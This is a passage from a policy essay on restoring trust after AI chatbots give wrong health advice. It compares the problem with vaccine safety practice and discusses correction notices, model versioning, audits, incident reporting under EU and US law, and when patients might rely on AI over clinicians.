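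Notices put users' privacy at risk, because someone has to keep the conversations and software has to search them for health questions that people may not have shared even with their family. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that attackers can sometimes work out whose data they have even after a company has removed the names. One compromise would be to show the correction in the original conversation when the user next opens it, so that no employee needs to know who asked. This would miss people who never return or who used the chatbot without an account.

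Reaching people who received wrong advice is much easier when the advice came from the institution's own assistant or a doctor who uses AI. The clinic has its patients' medical records and phone numbers, and it can add a line noting when a model contributed to the advice. A health agency that finds an outside chatbot garbling its guidance has no list of the people who received it. The agency can publish a general correction, but most readers will not have seen the error, and the correction will miss many people who did.

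### Messengers who use the same model

The Irish vaccine campaign relied partly on doctors, charities and other groups who could vouch for the vaccine without having to defend their own conduct. Such messengers help people only if they have some independent reason for what they say. A family doctor who checks a chatbot's answer by asking the same model reassures the patient but adds very little information about whether the answer is right.

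Even an expert who tries to check an AI may do it badly. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate mark, and told some that an AI had given the mark and others that a person had. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers in the experiment were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark when they thought it came from an AI. Doctors may be more careful, because they have more at stake in a scan than teachers have in an essay. But if doctors make the same mistake, asking one for a second opinion would do little to protect a patient from an AI's errors.

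A coalition could address this by explaining how its members checked the advice. A professional society might have two specialists answer the question from the original trials before they see the model's answer. Asking a second company's model is cheaper but less useful, because different models often make the same mistakes. Sparrow and Hatherley recommend that hospitals keep more than one system where they can, so that they have a backup, but warn that connecting each one to a hospital's records and routines is expensive.

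AI has also changed who delivers the message. Irish schools gave parents a summer to read about the HPV vaccine and talk to a doctor. Some parents would now spend that summer asking a chatbot. An accurate chatbot could answer more of their questions than a doctor has time for, but if the original problem was an error in the same chatbot, parents would keep hearing the error.

### Investigating a model that has changed

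Inquiries helped when they identified a problem and somebody then fixed it. Investigators looking into a vaccine can test other doses from the same batch. Those looking into a chatbot's answer need the exact version of the model, its hidden instructions, any documents it looked up and the whole conversation. If the company keeps only the newest version, an inquiry that starts six months later will examine a different system.

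Even a careful institution may lack part of the record. Sidhu and colleagues note that organisations running an AI system can't always see the context users gave it. If a doctor pasted half of a patient's history into a model and closed the window, the hospital may never learn what was missing.

Not knowing why a model produced a particular answer is a smaller obstacle than it sounds, though people often worry about it more. Sparrow and Hatherley, drawing on the philosopher Alex London, point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century without knowing how it worked. Investigators who have a saved version of a model can ask it the same question a thousand times, then change a few words and ask again. That would show them how often the model gives the dangerous answer and which wordings produce it, which is usually enough to decide whether to withdraw the model. Patients may still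 want a reason, and investigators can at least tell them honestly that they don't know why it happened, but that it happened in, say, 3% of tests.

Repeated testing doesn't work for suspected manipulation, because it can't show who changed the instructions or why. Outsiders could establish only that the answers on America.gov had changed. An institution that wants people to believe its account of such an episode needs a log of every change and who approved it, kept where the people who approve changes can't edit it.

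#### Reforms that outlast the model

Britain's Food Standards Agency removed a conflict of interest, and the reform remained useful as staff and ministers changed. A reform that repairs only one AI model may last just a few months, until a new model replaces that one. A lasting reform has to cover how the institution chooses, tests and supervises every later version. A hospital can write this into its contract with the supplier, including a right to return to the previous version if a new one does worse. A doctor can change how they check a model's advice but has little influence over the model. Hospitals and health agencies cannot impose reforms on outside chatbots, so the company or a regulator would have to do so.

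Outside audits could show patients whether a reform is real, which they can't see for themselves. But an audit that takes a year to publish, like Tiller's audit of five chatbots, mostly describes models that people have stopped using. An auditor would need to repeat the same questions every few weeks and keep some of them secret so that companies can't prepare. No published study appears to have tested whether such audits raise trust.

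### Being candid about what AI gets wrong

In the pandemic experiments, plain information about a vaccine's drawbacks increased trust in the health authorities, probably because an agency that volunteers bad news seems less likely to be hiding something worse. A line under every answer saying that AI can make mistakes doesn't have this effect. It appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart.

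A clinic could be more candid by publishing how often its AI assistant misses a serious condition, but some patients would then stop using the assistant even though it was better than their alternatives. Agencies faced the same dilemma over vaccines. Doctors are in the best position to be candid, because they can tell a patient that they disagree with the model's suggestion and that a blood test would settle the question. Mentioning the AI may slightly reduce the patient's trust in the doctor, but hiding it could reduce that trust more.

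An agency can test how accurately the most popular chatbots pass on its guidance and publish the results, even though it can't make an outside chatbot candid. That would also protect the agency from some of the blame when a chatbot gets the guidance wrong.

### Incident reporting on the model of vaccine safety

VAERS, the American vaccine safety system run by the CDC and the FDA, collects reports of illness after vaccination. Anyone can report a case without proving that the vaccine caused it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites VAERS as one of several examples to learn from, and calls a reporting system for AI a "critical first step" towards judging the costs and benefits of regulation. With a similar system for health advice, a hospital doctor who treated a patient's burst appendix after a chatbot had recommended waiting could report the case in five minutes.

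EU law comes closest to this. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline for reporting is 10 days after a death and 15 days in most other cases. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which include many outside chatbots, and that the office will receive serious incident reports.

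However, many of the Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the EU has postponed its rules for those systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products that existing safety laws cover. A general chatbot that someone asks about a rash may not count as high-risk. The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. They require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not to tell them when its advice was wrong.

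American state laws are meant for larger disasters. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. New York uses the same definition. A chatbot giving one patient the wrong dose would almost certainly not count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found in May that no incident reporting scheme covered the vast majority of AI systems in use worldwide.

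Industries with a long history of accidents also collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system of this kind for AI. A pharmacist who spots a chatbot's wrong dose before the patient takes it has learned something useful but usually has no official place to report it.

#### Why a pile of reports can mislead

Incident reports alone can't show how dangerous an AI system is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Chen, Chhun and colleagues, 2026) explains that we also need to know how many people use the system and what share of incidents are reported. A chatbot with a hundred million users will produce more reports than one with a thousand, even if it is far safer. The problem is manageable for self-driving cars, because companies must report incidents and researchers can divide the number of incidents by the distance driven.

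Vaccine reports have the same weakness. In Denmark, reports of suspected side effects from the HPV vaccine multiplied as alarming stories spread, although the vaccine had not caused the illnesses. A public list of AI incidents could start a scare about a good system in the same way. Vaccine researchers check suspicious patterns against medical records, comparing people who had the vaccine with people who didn't. To do the same for AI, researchers would need to know which patients had asked a chatbot. The chatbot companies hold that data, and again patients may not want it shared.

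Regulators would also have to decide how to count AI errors. If one model gives the same wrong answer to 10,000 people, a regulator could record one incident or 10,000. Recording one makes the error look trivial, but recording 10,000 could make it look like a catastrophe even if someone fixed the fault in an hour and most of those people never acted on the answer.

No study appears to show that incident reporting, saved versions, notices or clearer liability increases public trust in AI advice. VAERS has existed since 1990, but trust in the CDC still fell steeply. These measures are still worth having because they help institutions find and correct errors, which makes the institutions more trustworthy whether or not the public notices.

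### Should people return to the institution at all?

All of these remedies assume that winning back trust in the institution is a good aim. It may not be if an AI gives better advice. In Microsoft's 2026 study, an AI system diagnosed simulated patients more accurately than physicians did, both in the difficult journal cases and in more typical emergency cases. Sparrow and Hatherley argue that once a machine brings about better outcomes for patients, doctors will have a duty to defer to it. A campaign that persuaded patients to rely on a doctor instead of a better chatbot would then do harm, even if it restored trust. An accurate chatbot could also serve parents better than the CDC's current advice on childhood vaccines.

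But people don't reliably shift their trust to the more accurate adviser. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants followed a language model 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, so preferring the model may have been sensible. But the same people would probably have struggled to notice if the model had been wrong, since participants who got no feedback followed an inaccurate model about half the time. When a patient leaves a clinic for a chatbot, the chatbot may be more persuasive without being more accurate.

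Sparrow and Hatherley also warn that if every hospital has a duty to use the best machine, they may all end up with the same one. A single fault could then harm hundreds of thousands of patients, and doctors who have deferred to the machine for years may no longer have the skill to notice. This is a strong argument for keeping some independent human expertise, even if everyday diagnoses are less accurate as a result, but a weaker one for asking an individual patient to accept the worse diagnosis, since that patient takes the risk and everyone else gets the benefit. Hospitals could instead pay some doctors to keep diagnosing without AI and compare the results.

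Chatbots also depend on the institutions they might replace. A chatbot can explain a measles outbreak, but somebody has to test the samples, count the cases and run the vaccine trials that it summarises. If people stop answering the health agency's calls, the chatbot's advice will eventually get worse too.

Whether people should trust the institution or the AI therefore depends on the task. A patient with stomach pain after a weight-loss injection may do best to describe it to a good chatbot first, if the chatbot is more likely than a busy nurse to consider pancreatitis. The clinic still has to do the blood test and treat any inflammation, so the patient needs to trust the clinic enough to go when the chatbot recommends it.
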